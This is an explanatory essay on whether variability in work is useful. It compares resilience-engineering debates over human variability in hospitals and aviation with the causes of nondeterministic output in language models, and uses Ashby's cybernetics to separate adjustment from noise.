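# Random variation in AI outputs: a source of resilience or a hazard?

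## What is performance variability, and why do some safety researchers value it?

A language model is a program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned from a large body of writing. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, to carry out a task with several steps. Either one often produces different results when given the same job twice. That variation may help, if one attempt succeeds where another fails, or it may only make the system harder to trust. Part of the thinking on which to expect comes from the study of how hospitals, airlines and power stations stay safe, a field that originally focused on people.

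Safety researchers use the term performance variability for differences in how someone does a piece of work from one occasion to the next. Resilience engineering, a school of safety research that took shape in the 2000s, studies how systems keep working under expected and unexpected conditions. Its members came to see much of this variability as the reason work succeeds. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper, applies this argument to health care. It was inspired by a EUROCONTROL document of the same title on air traffic control.

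### Two definitions of safety

Safety-I is Hollnagel's name for the idea that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. On this view, accidents happen because a part failed (a device, a procedure or a person), and the remedy is to repair that part or put a barrier around it. Hollnagel and colleagues trace this approach to the assumptions that an analyst can understand a system by taking it apart and that each part either works or has failed, a property they call bimodality. People fit this scheme badly because they are the most variable parts, so managers who accept it write detailed procedures and press staff to follow them.

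Some safety researchers object that when an activity fails once in 10,000 times, investigators and regulators spend nearly all their effort on that one failure and little on the 9,999 successes. Hospitals have much higher failure rates, from a few percent up to 10 percent depending on how one counts, but their successes still far outnumber their failures. The researchers propose an alternative called Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. Improving safety in this sense requires first finding out why things go right as often as they do.

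Hollnagel and colleagues argue that people adjust their work. They use "work-as-imagined" for the picture managers and designers have of how staff do a job, and "work-as-done" for what staff actually do. The two differ because nobody can specify the work completely. A modern hospital changes faster than anyone can describe it, and the conditions on a given day, from staffing to interruptions, never quite match the ones the procedure was written for. Following every instruction would bring the hospital to a halt. A clinical guideline for headache or asthma can run to fifty pages or more, which no emergency doctor can work through for each patient. Some public health systems formally have over 2,000 policies in force.

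So staff adapt procedures to the conditions they face, but only approximately. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* explains that time, staff and information are always finite, so the fit cannot be exact. A nurse with four minutes and half the facts looks for a response that is good enough, and usually finds one. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a handbook for modelling how variability in one activity affects others, adds that people mostly know what to expect and can compensate when an approximation is a little off.

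The school's boldest claim is that success and failure have the same source, the ordinary adjustments people make as they work. Hollnagel contrasts this with what he calls the "hypothesis of different causes", the belief that things go well and badly for different sorts of reasons. He argues that safety managers need that belief because without it they would have to admit that removing the causes of bad outcomes might also remove the causes of good ones. If the same adjustments produce both, an organisation that suppresses variability to prevent failures cannot expect to keep its successes. Investigators also will not always find one large error behind an accident. A single adjustment is rarely big enough to do much harm, and Hollnagel attributes some accidents to several ordinary adjustments that coincided and amplified one another.

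### Infusions in an intensive care unit

In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, for example, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) examined how staff give drugs by drip and pump in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands. The sequence is simple in principle: a doctor writes a prescription, a nurse gathers the drug, a second nurse checks it, and the infusion starts.

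In practice, staff sometimes give a drug before the prescription is written. A doctor who is busy putting a line into a patient's vein may order a drug aloud and write the prescription afterwards. When a continuous infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free, the nurse may continue it, expecting an order to follow. In both cases, somebody then has to make sure that the written order arrives. Staff also take more precautions when the danger is greater. Two nurses should hear a spoken order for a high-risk drug, but this is not required for a low-risk one. An experienced nurse giving a familiar, low-risk drug may get a brief double check, while a trainee handling a dangerous one gets a methodical review of every item. If a patient has too few usable access points, a nurse may give an urgent drug through one in poor condition, because the delay would be worse than the risk of infection.

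The spoken order shows how a benefit and a risk might share a source. It saves minutes that the patient may not have, but the dose could be misheard. A computer system that refused to release any drug without a written prescription would remove both the risk and the time saving, and Furniss and colleagues warn that such a design could be disastrous in urgent cases.

But the same ward has removed variability elsewhere. Variation in the strength of a drug is no use to anyone there, so the ward buys high-risk infusions ready-made instead of relying on whoever mixes the syringe, and its pumps have programmed dose limits. The study covers a single unit, and some of the researchers were on its staff. It is good evidence of how and why nurses adjust, but it did not measure what happened to patients, so it does not show how often the adjustments did more good than harm.

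### What the claim covers

The white paper is explicitly about people and organisations. It accepts that the two-state picture "is valid for technological systems and their components", and EUROCONTROL's version for aviation makes the same concession. A person, by contrast, does sometimes better and sometimes worse but never stops functioning altogether as a pump does, and no manager can swap a person for a spare.

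Hollnagel and colleagues also explain how technology and people depend on each other. Technology can run by itself as long as its surroundings are fully specified and nothing varies unexpectedly. A hospital cannot meet those conditions, so people have to absorb the excess variability. "Variability" therefore refers both to the outside changes that threaten the machine and to the way a nurse varies her work to deal with them, and Hollnagel and colleagues praise only the second kind.

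A language model is technology, but "works or has failed" describes it poorly, since one model may give a good answer, a middling one and a wrong one to the same question. That variation alone does not put it among the things whose variability these researchers valued. Whether it belongs there depends on what they valued human variability for, and their wording on this is loose.

Their glossary calls adjustments "a main reason for performance variability", which implies that there are other reasons. They mention some when discussing passing conditions that might lie behind an accident, such as a nurse's headache or a department celebrating the wedding of a doctor's daughter. A headache can change how a nurse works, but the change isn't a response to the patient's needs. When they explain why an organisation should want variability, they speak of "intelligent adjustments" and of people fitting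 what they do to the demands of the situation, and no longer mention causes like headaches.

Furniss and colleagues made the same division openly. They left out the usual failure modes, such as skipping a step or performing the right action on the wrong object. They granted that these could also count as everyday variability and that a full picture would include them, but they wanted to study variability as something inevitable and potentially useful. That is reasonable for a study of trade-offs. However, their results cannot establish whether variability in the wide sense is useful, because they excluded the plainly useless part from the start.

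The argument from underspecified work has a similar limit. If procedures never quite match conditions, somebody must fit the work to the conditions, so the work should differ when the conditions do. But this doesn't show that the work should differ when the conditions are the same. If a nurse tossed a coin to decide how thoroughly to check each infusion, her checks would vary as much as her colleagues' do, but the trainee with the dangerous drug would be no more likely than anyone else to get a careful check.

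An adjustment is a change in how someone does the work in response to the situation, while noise is the variation that remains when the situation stays the same. Hollnagel and colleagues argue for adjustment. In human work, noise comes with it, because hurried judgements err in different directions and a rule strict enough to prevent those errors will often prevent the judgement as well. Their warning that constraining variability is counterproductive seems most charitably read as a practical claim about people and rules, which holds where adjustment and noise are hard to separate. The ward did separate them by using ready-made syringes, and the study recorded no loss as a result.

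### Boundaries, brakes and the meaning of "right"

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most thorough critic of Safety-II. She writes in *Safety-III* that standard safety engineering treats variability as a safety concern only when behaviour leaves safe boundaries. Variability within those boundaries may still affect quality or efficiency. Engineers work out in advance which system states could lead to a loss, then design the system to avoid those states or recover from them.

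Nobody wants car brakes, anaesthesia equipment or heart monitors to behave differently from one use to the next. Leveson concedes that Hollnagel was probably not thinking of hardware, so these examples are a weak reply to him. Her examples involving people are stronger. A driver who has to stop suddenly should brake without deliberating, and a pilot with twenty seconds left needs a trained response because there is no time to reason from first principles. Airlines also require pilots to lock the cockpit door. A Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, but Leveson still thinks the rule is right because the need to keep attackers out is much more common than the need to let a captain back in. If she is right, Hollnagel's general statement that constraints cannot prevent failures is too strong.

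The best reply drops the general claim and keeps the point about underspecified work. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves say that well-engineered, easily understood systems, such as those in manufacturing, need little adjustment. In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) draw a rule of thumb from this, which is to standardise work that repeats under similar conditions and leave room for judgement where conditions vary. A specialised clinic that performs one operation many times a week does well with strict routines. An emergency department can't control how many ambulances arrive or how many hospital beds are free, so its doctors adapt by ordering tests early, moving between patients while they wait for results, and opening up extra space. Leveson would not object to this, since she writes that people usually vary their performance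 for very good reasons and that engineers count on them to do so.

Leveson acknowledges that her own criterion, "harmless inside the boundary", is of limited use to people who cannot see the boundary. Following the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, she observes that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the edge of safe behaviour, and often learn where it is only by going over it. For example, a nurse skips a step, nothing happens, and skipping it becomes normal. Leveson sees this as a reason to analyse hazards beforehand and to distrust lessons drawn from success, since a long run without accidents mostly makes people confident.

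She also finds "go right" too vague. A chemical plant can go right by meeting its daily quota while releasing more poison into its surroundings, and a hospital can serve meals that patients enjoy more without becoming any safer. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, give the example of a car that pulls to one side while its driver constantly corrects the steering. The driver keeps it on the road, but it is unclear whether the car counts as a success. Hollnagel and colleagues offer a rough definition, which is that things go right when outcomes are intended and acceptable, and when everyday work achieves its stated purposes. This settles the hospital case, but the chemical plant is harder because the answer depends on whether anybody listed clean air among its purposes. Someone therefore has to write down what must not happen before counting successes, and doing so brings back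 a good deal of Safety-I.

Leveson questions Hollnagel's claim that success and failure share a source, saying she cannot tell what it would mean for things to go right and wrong "in the same way". Investigators already know why drivers normally brake in time, and they need to find out why a particular driver did not. Yet a real case she describes fits Hollnagel's claim fairly well. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. This time the operation was of a new kind that required the drug, and nobody had told her. She did what she had always done, but the conditions had changed. An investigator would need to know both her ordinary practice and how this operation differed, and one who looked only for an error would probably look no further than the nurse. The case supports the modest claim that the same ordinary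 conduct can lead to success or failure. It does not show that most failures arise this way, and a brake failure caused by a worn lining clearly does not.

### Coping and prevention

Ale and colleagues worry less about definitions than about how adopting Safety-II affects an organisation. Analysing possible faults is expensive, and so are the barriers it recommends. Managers who believe that clever staff will cope with whatever happens can save money on both, but are then surprised by events that an analysis would have revealed. They think the danger is greatest in industries with large fixed assets and a long record of coping, where structures such as bridges can deteriorate unnoticed until they collapse. They accept that staff often have to bend rules to keep things moving, as work-to-rule strikes demonstrate. But they conclude that variability is "more a threat than an asset", and that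 organisations should reduce it as far as is reasonably achievable.

Defenders of Safety-II reply that nobody recommended giving up prevention, and this is accurate about what Hollnagel and colleagues wrote. They present the two views of safety as complementary, say that most adverse events are simple enough for the older methods, and tell readers to stay alert to the possibility of failure. But the reply does not fully answer the objection, which is about what a manager with a budget to cut will take away from the theory. Ale and colleagues support the objection with general reasoning and a few cases, without data on whether organisations that adopted Safety-II spent less on prevention, so the worry is plausible but unproven.

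Their second criticism is that an analyst who asks only whether a system kept working may overlook the people it harmed. After a Martinair jet crashed at Faro in Portugal, killing more than fifty people, the airport reopened within 24 hours, so the airport itself was very resilient. The example is a fair warning to consider who and what counts as part of a system. It is less relevant to variability, because any definition of acceptable outcomes that included the passengers would count Faro as a disaster.

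Leveson offers a more constructive answer to the worry about coping. People can adapt only if the designers have made it possible. They need some sign that a hazardous state has arisen, accurate information about the system in time to act on it, and a means of intervening. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, highly trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, and the loss of power disabled the instruments they needed to monitor the reactors. Hospitals install backup generators for the same reason, rather than rely on surgeons to improvise without power. On this account, adaptive capacity, the ability to change how one works when conditions depart from the plan, is partly a product of the preventive engineering that Ale and colleagues fear it will displace.

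It is still unclear how much cultivating performance variability improves an organisation's safety. Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, found few examples of anyone developing an intervention from it and testing the result. Researchers have described everyday work in many settings but have often struggled to show that the work improved afterwards. Choosing a measure is also difficult, because counting adverse events would mean judging Safety-II by the standard it was meant to replace.

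## Why does the same prompt give different outputs?

The nurses in the intensive care unit often varied their work for reasons an observer could identify, but these adjustments were mixed with random variation. The sources of variation are easier to separate in a language model, which produces text through a sequence of computations. Engineers can locate some of the steps that introduce variation and can sometimes switch them off.

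### From scores to a token

The model takes in the text so far as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier continuations. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

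Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Temperature changes how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring token, but it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

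The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, a number between 0.67 and 0.91 the second, and a higher number the third. Computers usually generate such numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. A random draw is therefore repeatable in principle, if the probabilities are also the same each time.

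Many systems also exclude low-ranked tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the first two tokens in the example add up to 0.91, so the third drops out and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. A real vocabulary contains many thousands of improbable tokens whose small probabilities add up, and a cut-off removes most of them.

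At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token. Engineers call this greedy selection.

### How one draw changes the rest

The model adds the selected token to the text and computes new scores from the longer text, so every later probability depends on the earlier draws. If the three scores in the example recurred at every step, two separate runs at T = 1 would pick the same token about 51 percent of the time (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²) and would match for ten tokens in a row only about once in 800 attempts. Real text is more predictable than this because many tokens are nearly certain given the ones before them. But a long answer usually contains some open choices, and a single one can change the rest of the answer. If someone asks whether a contract clause is enforceable, an answer that opens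 with "Yes" or "No" will tend to continue with reasons for that conclusion.

Tools enlarge the difference between runs, which in a chat may be a change in wording that leaves the advice the same. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. In one run the agent opens the test file, and in another it searches the code for the error message. The tool returns different text in each case, and the model reads that text before its next step, so the two runs now have different evidence. Once the agent edits a file, the program also differs between the runs. The next test may then give different results, and the runs can end with different programs.

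### Why temperature zero is not enough

On commercial services, identical prompts often give different outputs even under greedy selection, which involves no random draw and so should give the same output each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI research group Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this to rounding and to the way servers share their hardware.

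The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it stores most numbers with a limited count of digits. With three significant digits, 1230 plus 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

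Models run on graphics chips (GPUs), whose many processors work at once. The programs that generate text rarely add up results in whatever order the processors finish, a point *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also makes. Adding them in that order would make the total vary by chance, which was a common explanation for differing outputs. But when the group multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

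The order of the additions depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A server processes requests together in a batch because this is much faster, and the GPU programs, known as kernels, divide up long sums according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each processor can do whole sums alone, but in a small one, several processors may share a sum and combine their parts at the end. This changes the order of the additions and so the last digits of the scores. The same prompt sent twice may therefore get slightly different scores because the service was busier the second time. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their internal sub-networks, and according to *DiFR* (2025), other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks a token passes through.

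A shift this small usually doesn't change the output, but it can when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If the scores are 2.0001 and 2.0000, a shift of 0.0002 can reverse their order, and greedy selection then picks the other token. The output can also change at a higher temperature, even with a fixed seed. If the random number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, a small shift in the scores can change which side it falls on.

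Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". At least 72 of the 80 versions came from later splits among the 992. Both birthplaces are correct, so this split did no harm. The experiment used one prompt and one model, and does not show how often a near tie decides something that matters.

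In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of prompts on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server that batched them as they arrived, and compared 512 tokens of output for each. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and for some requests all 512 did. After the first mismatch, most outputs differed from the originals again almost immediately. The comparison counts paraphrases and contradictions alike as mismatches, so it doesn't show how often the meaning changed.

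### Making the computation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation, in which the kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. For example, to process 1,000 earlier tokens, one of the kernels always cuts them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces to keep the chip busy. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but computation was slower. In a separate test, a smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

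Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon added modes of this kind. Gond and colleagues objected that these modes slow every request on the server. With 11 requests running together, their server produced 931 tokens a second, but when one of them needed repeatable output, all 11 had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recomputes the recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back. *CoRun* (2026) instead uses padding and scheduling to control the shape of the batch, since most kernels give a token the same result anywhere within a batch of a given shape.

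Besides batching, scores can also change when a server cuts a long prompt into chunks of different sizes or reuses stored work from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, varied these conditions as well as the batch and compared the scores bit by bit. They tested vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes in four configurations. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four passed every test. On another small model, Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test, including the one that varied only the batch. This is a stricter standard than most users need, because a difference in the last bit of a score often changes no word. But the mismatches show that a server setting labeled "deterministic" does not guarantee identical scores.

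Qin and colleagues also built a server, Vosti, that keeps the order of operations fixed under all these conditions, and they used computer-checked proofs to verify much of its design. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program. They define inference as deterministic if it gives the same outputs whenever the model, its setup, the prompt and the starting state of the random number generator are the same. A system can meet this definition at any temperature, and even when its answers are wrong. The commentary *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* adds that people may find an error harder to notice when it is the same every time.

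### What users can still set

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can choose the temperature, the seed and the kernels. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have less control, and on several recent models they cannot change the temperature.

OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists a temperature setting from 0 to 2, with a default of 1, but warns that support differs by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That option is available on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic has similar restrictions. It states that requests with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k return an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that these settings can also cause errors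 on Claude Haiku 5.5. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature customers may set for that model. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated, and a developer who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on its forum could not find an equivalent in the company's newer Responses interface. The seed never guaranteed identical outputs. OpenAI says outputs will "mostly" be identical when the seed, the settings and the "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the current model weights and server configuration, all match. Microsoft warns that raising the limit on output length generally makes responses less repeatable, even with a seed. This would make sense if each additional token brings another chance of a near tie.

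### Four sources of variation

When a chatbot changes its answer, the cause may be random sampling, numerical effects, a difference in the input, or a change to the model or its settings.

Differences in the input are easy to overlook. Two colleagues may type the same question, but their accounts may hold different stored instructions or earlier conversations, which the model also receives. Small changes in wording can matter too. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* mentions safeguards that hold under one wording of a request and fail under a slightly different one. Batch-invariant kernels would not prevent this.

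The model can also change while its name stays the same. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI updated the model it offers as "chat-latest", and it has promised further regular updates (*Changelog*, 2026). Customers can avoid this by asking for a dated version, but OpenAI may still alter the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Companies also retire dated versions. Anthropic scheduled the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, after which customers of its service could no longer repeat earlier runs on it.

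Only random sampling and numerical effects produce noise, because a different input or a changed model alters the situation itself. The effect of the other requests in a batch is noise for the user, because they have no bearing on the user's task and, as Thinking Machines Lab points out, the user neither sees nor controls them. The lab acknowledges that a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give exactly the same outputs, so one could still count the batch as part of the situation.

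A tester can measure the noise by sending the same complete context to the same dated version many times. If the service allows greedy selection, repeating the test at temperature zero shows how much of the spread comes from numerical effects alone. On models that reject the setting, the tester can measure only the combined effect of random sampling and numerical effects. To test an agent, the tester must also restore every file to its starting state and make the tools return the same replies to the same requests. If the agent searches the live web, two runs an hour apart may receive different pages for the same query. Without a log of what each run received, nobody can tell whether the runs diverged because of a random draw or because the web had changed.

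## Is a sampled output an adjustment or noise?

A tester who has logged what each run received can compare outputs within one situation and between situations. This matters because safety researchers did not value every kind of variability in human work. Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, describe the variability behind both success and failure as "context-conditioned". A rule of probability, the law of total variance, shows how much of a system's variation fits that description:

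$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid C]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)]$$

Here $Y$ is the output, written as a number, and $C$ is the situation. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. $E[Y \mid C]$ is the average output in a given situation, so $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid C])$, the situational variance, measures how much that average varies across situations. $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)$ is the variance among repeated outputs in one situation, and its average over all situations is the noise.

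Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort messages from patients, half of them urgent and half routine. The model either escalates a message to a doctor (Y = 1) or leaves it in the queue (Y = 0). Four versions of the model would divide their variance as follows:

| Urgent messages escalated | Routine messages escalated | Situational variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
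| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A yes-or-no output with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). Each version escalates half of all messages, so its total variance is 0.25, and someone who saw only the list of decisions could not distinguish a careful system from a coin toss. One version escalates 90 percent of urgent messages and 10 percent of routine ones. Both rates are 0.4 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the situational variance is 0.4², or 0.16. The noise within each group is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

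The split depends on what Y measures. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to test scores. In comparisons between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the variance came from repeated answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, but from differences between questions at 0.2. The total stayed about the same. But the questions differed in difficulty, which can make scores vary between questions even when a model has not adjusted to anything. To detect adjustment, Y has to record what the system does instead of how well it scores.

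The same set of answers can vary mostly because of noise on one measure and mostly because of the prompt on another. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, collecting 100 answers from each model to each of ten versions of the prompt. Differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 11 percent of the variance in how original the ideas were and 34 percent of the variance in how many there were. Those shares are low partly because the totals include differences between models. Within a single model, the figures imply that noise made up about 18 percent of the variance in originality and 69 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. The prompt largely determined how original a model's answers were, but had much less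 influence on how many ideas they contained.

### Following the wrong feature

Some of the ten prompts differed from the basic one only in phrasing, order or spelling mistakes, none of which should matter to somebody who wants uses for a bottle. Any response to such features still counts towards situational variance. To separate it out, let $F$ stand for the features of the situation that ought to affect the response, and apply the law a second time:

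$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid F]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid C] \mid F)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)]$$

The new middle term is the variation caused by features of the situation that don't matter. Suppose the clinic's model escalated every message typed in capitals, and urgent and routine messages were equally likely to be typed that way. Its entire variance of 0.25 would fall in this term. The model would have no noise, but it would be no better than a coin toss at finding urgent messages.

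Fixing the random seed can produce the same result. Suppose the software derived the seed from each message's reference number. Each message would then always get the same decision, but whether its seed was favourable would have nothing to do with its urgency. The variance would move from noise to the middle term, but the decisions would be no better.

Real models respond to features that should not matter. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested models as judges that choose between two options. Adding colloquial particles to the text changed 12.0 percent of a Llama model's verdicts, even though the model used greedy selection. The figure for a GPT model was about 2 percent, and newer or larger judges were generally steadier. In *Not ready for the bench* (2025), researchers asked models how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text, and found that changing the format of the question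 could lead to a very different conclusion.

Low noise and excessive sensitivity can occur together. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of research at Nanyang Technological University, reports that language models often match people's accuracy without reproducing their noise, and often react more sharply than people do to small changes in the situation. Whether a sharp reaction is an advantage depends on whether the change mattered.

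Human decisions can also fail to track the relevant feature. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared how experts and models assessed neurodevelopmental disorders. Neither group showed a statistically significant relationship between how well an assessor thought people functioned and how often that assessor granted disability benefits. The missing correlation is weak evidence about what drove the decisions, but it doesn't support the idea that human variation reliably follows need.

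### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A common argument for variability is that a system facing many possible disturbances needs many possible responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), stated this argument mathematically in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Ashby described a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, then a regulator sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, a regulator that always makes the same move gets as many different outcomes as there are disturbances. With two moves it can at best halve that number, and with three it can at best reduce it to a third. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, a press photographer with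 twenty subjects at different distances and in different light needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, applied this idea to AI in *Ashby taught us we have to fight fire with fire* (2026). He uses language models to reshape awkward data files and write short scripts, and describes this as using one very complex system against the complexity of others. This is a fair use of Ashby's law, which sets the minimum variety a regulator needs. But a large repertoire does not ensure that the regulator picks the right response, and Ashby's more general version of the law includes a term for this.

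That version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. If E is the outcome, then

$$H(E) \geq H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R)$$

The minimum falls as $H(R)$, the total variety of the regulator's moves, increases. It rises with $H(R \mid D)$, which is the regulator's noise, or the uncertainty about its move that remains when the disturbance is known. Ashby pointed out that the minimum is lowest when $H(R \mid D)$ is zero, so that the disturbance completely determines the move.

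One of Ashby's exercises concerns a car whose back wheels are skidding to the left or the right. Suppose both directions are equally likely, so that H(D) is 1 bit, and the driver recovers only by turning the wheel towards the side to which the tail is moving. A driver who always does this turns left half the time and right half the time, so H(R) is 1 bit, H(R | D) is 0, and the uncertainty in the outcome can fall to zero. A driver who chooses at random also turns each way half the time, but H(R | D) is now 1 bit, and the outcome remains as uncertain as the skid. If the driver turns the correct way nine times in ten, the uncertainty in the outcome can fall only to about 0.47 bits. All three drivers vary their steering equally, but the variation helps only to the extent that it carries information about the skid.

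Ashby also described a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The beam's angle to the ground keeps changing while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. In the Safety-II account of skilled work, nurses likewise vary what they do to keep the result acceptable. If the searchlight's mounting shook, the beam would vary more and miss the aircraft more often.

The law assumes that the table of outcomes is fixed and that an unchanging regulator would leave the outcome at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Often the world absorbs some of the disturbance by itself, as thick walls do with changes in the weather, and Ashby subtracted a further constant to allow for this. Low entropy also does not guarantee success. A driver who always turned the wrong way would spin every time, so the outcome entropy would be zero. Ashby therefore specified a set of acceptable outcomes and counted a regulator as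 successful only if it kept the result within that set.

### Why the simplest best regulator is deterministic

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) went further and proved that a regulator can give up random choice without any loss. The proof assumes that events occur with fixed frequencies and that a fixed rule turns each event and response into an outcome. A regulator is a list of probabilities, one for each possible response to each event, and the best regulators minimize the entropy of the outcomes.

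The proof begins by supposing that one of these best regulators sometimes answers the same event with a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes with one that leads to outcome B. Say A and B are the only outcomes and occur 60 and 40 percent of the time. If the regulator used the first response somewhat more often and the second less, the split might become 70 to 30, and the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. The regulator was therefore not one of the best, so all the responses a best regulator uses for a given event must lead to the same outcome. It can keep any one of them and drop the others, which leaves one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest kind of best regulator. A more complicated one may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't change the entropy.

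The conclusion also holds if a system is judged by how good its outcomes are, as most people would judge it, rather than by their entropy. If a system picks at random among several responses, its expected score is the average of their expected scores, weighted by how often it picks each. That average cannot exceed the highest of those scores. If the system could identify the response with the highest expected score, it would therefore do at least as well by always giving that one, even with information about only part of the situation.

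This result holds only if the frequencies of events stay constant, or change slowly enough for the regulator to keep up, and don't depend on the regulator's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can learn to beat a fixed choice but not a random one. The theorem also compares complete rules whose results are already settled, so it doesn't cover a system that has to try responses to find out which works. Nor does it cover a system that makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it allows only one response to each event.

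The claim in Conant and Ashby's title is more doubtful than the point about randomness. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that they showed only that a best regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose a response. Such a regulator need not contain a model of the system in the usual sense. So even with this theorem, a language model's good answers would not prove that it represents the situation internally.

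### How sharp is the contrast?

In *On variability*, a post from February 2026, Hochstein accepts the resilience engineers' case for human variability. He also notes that programmers dislike nondeterminism in their tools, and quotes a technology executive whose bank customers expect a transfer of $10 to be exactly $10. He argues that language models depend on variability, since people preferred their output once engineers had added randomness to the choice of words. But he thinks the models lack adaptive capacity, and he expects software companies to need human staff on call for the rest of his career.

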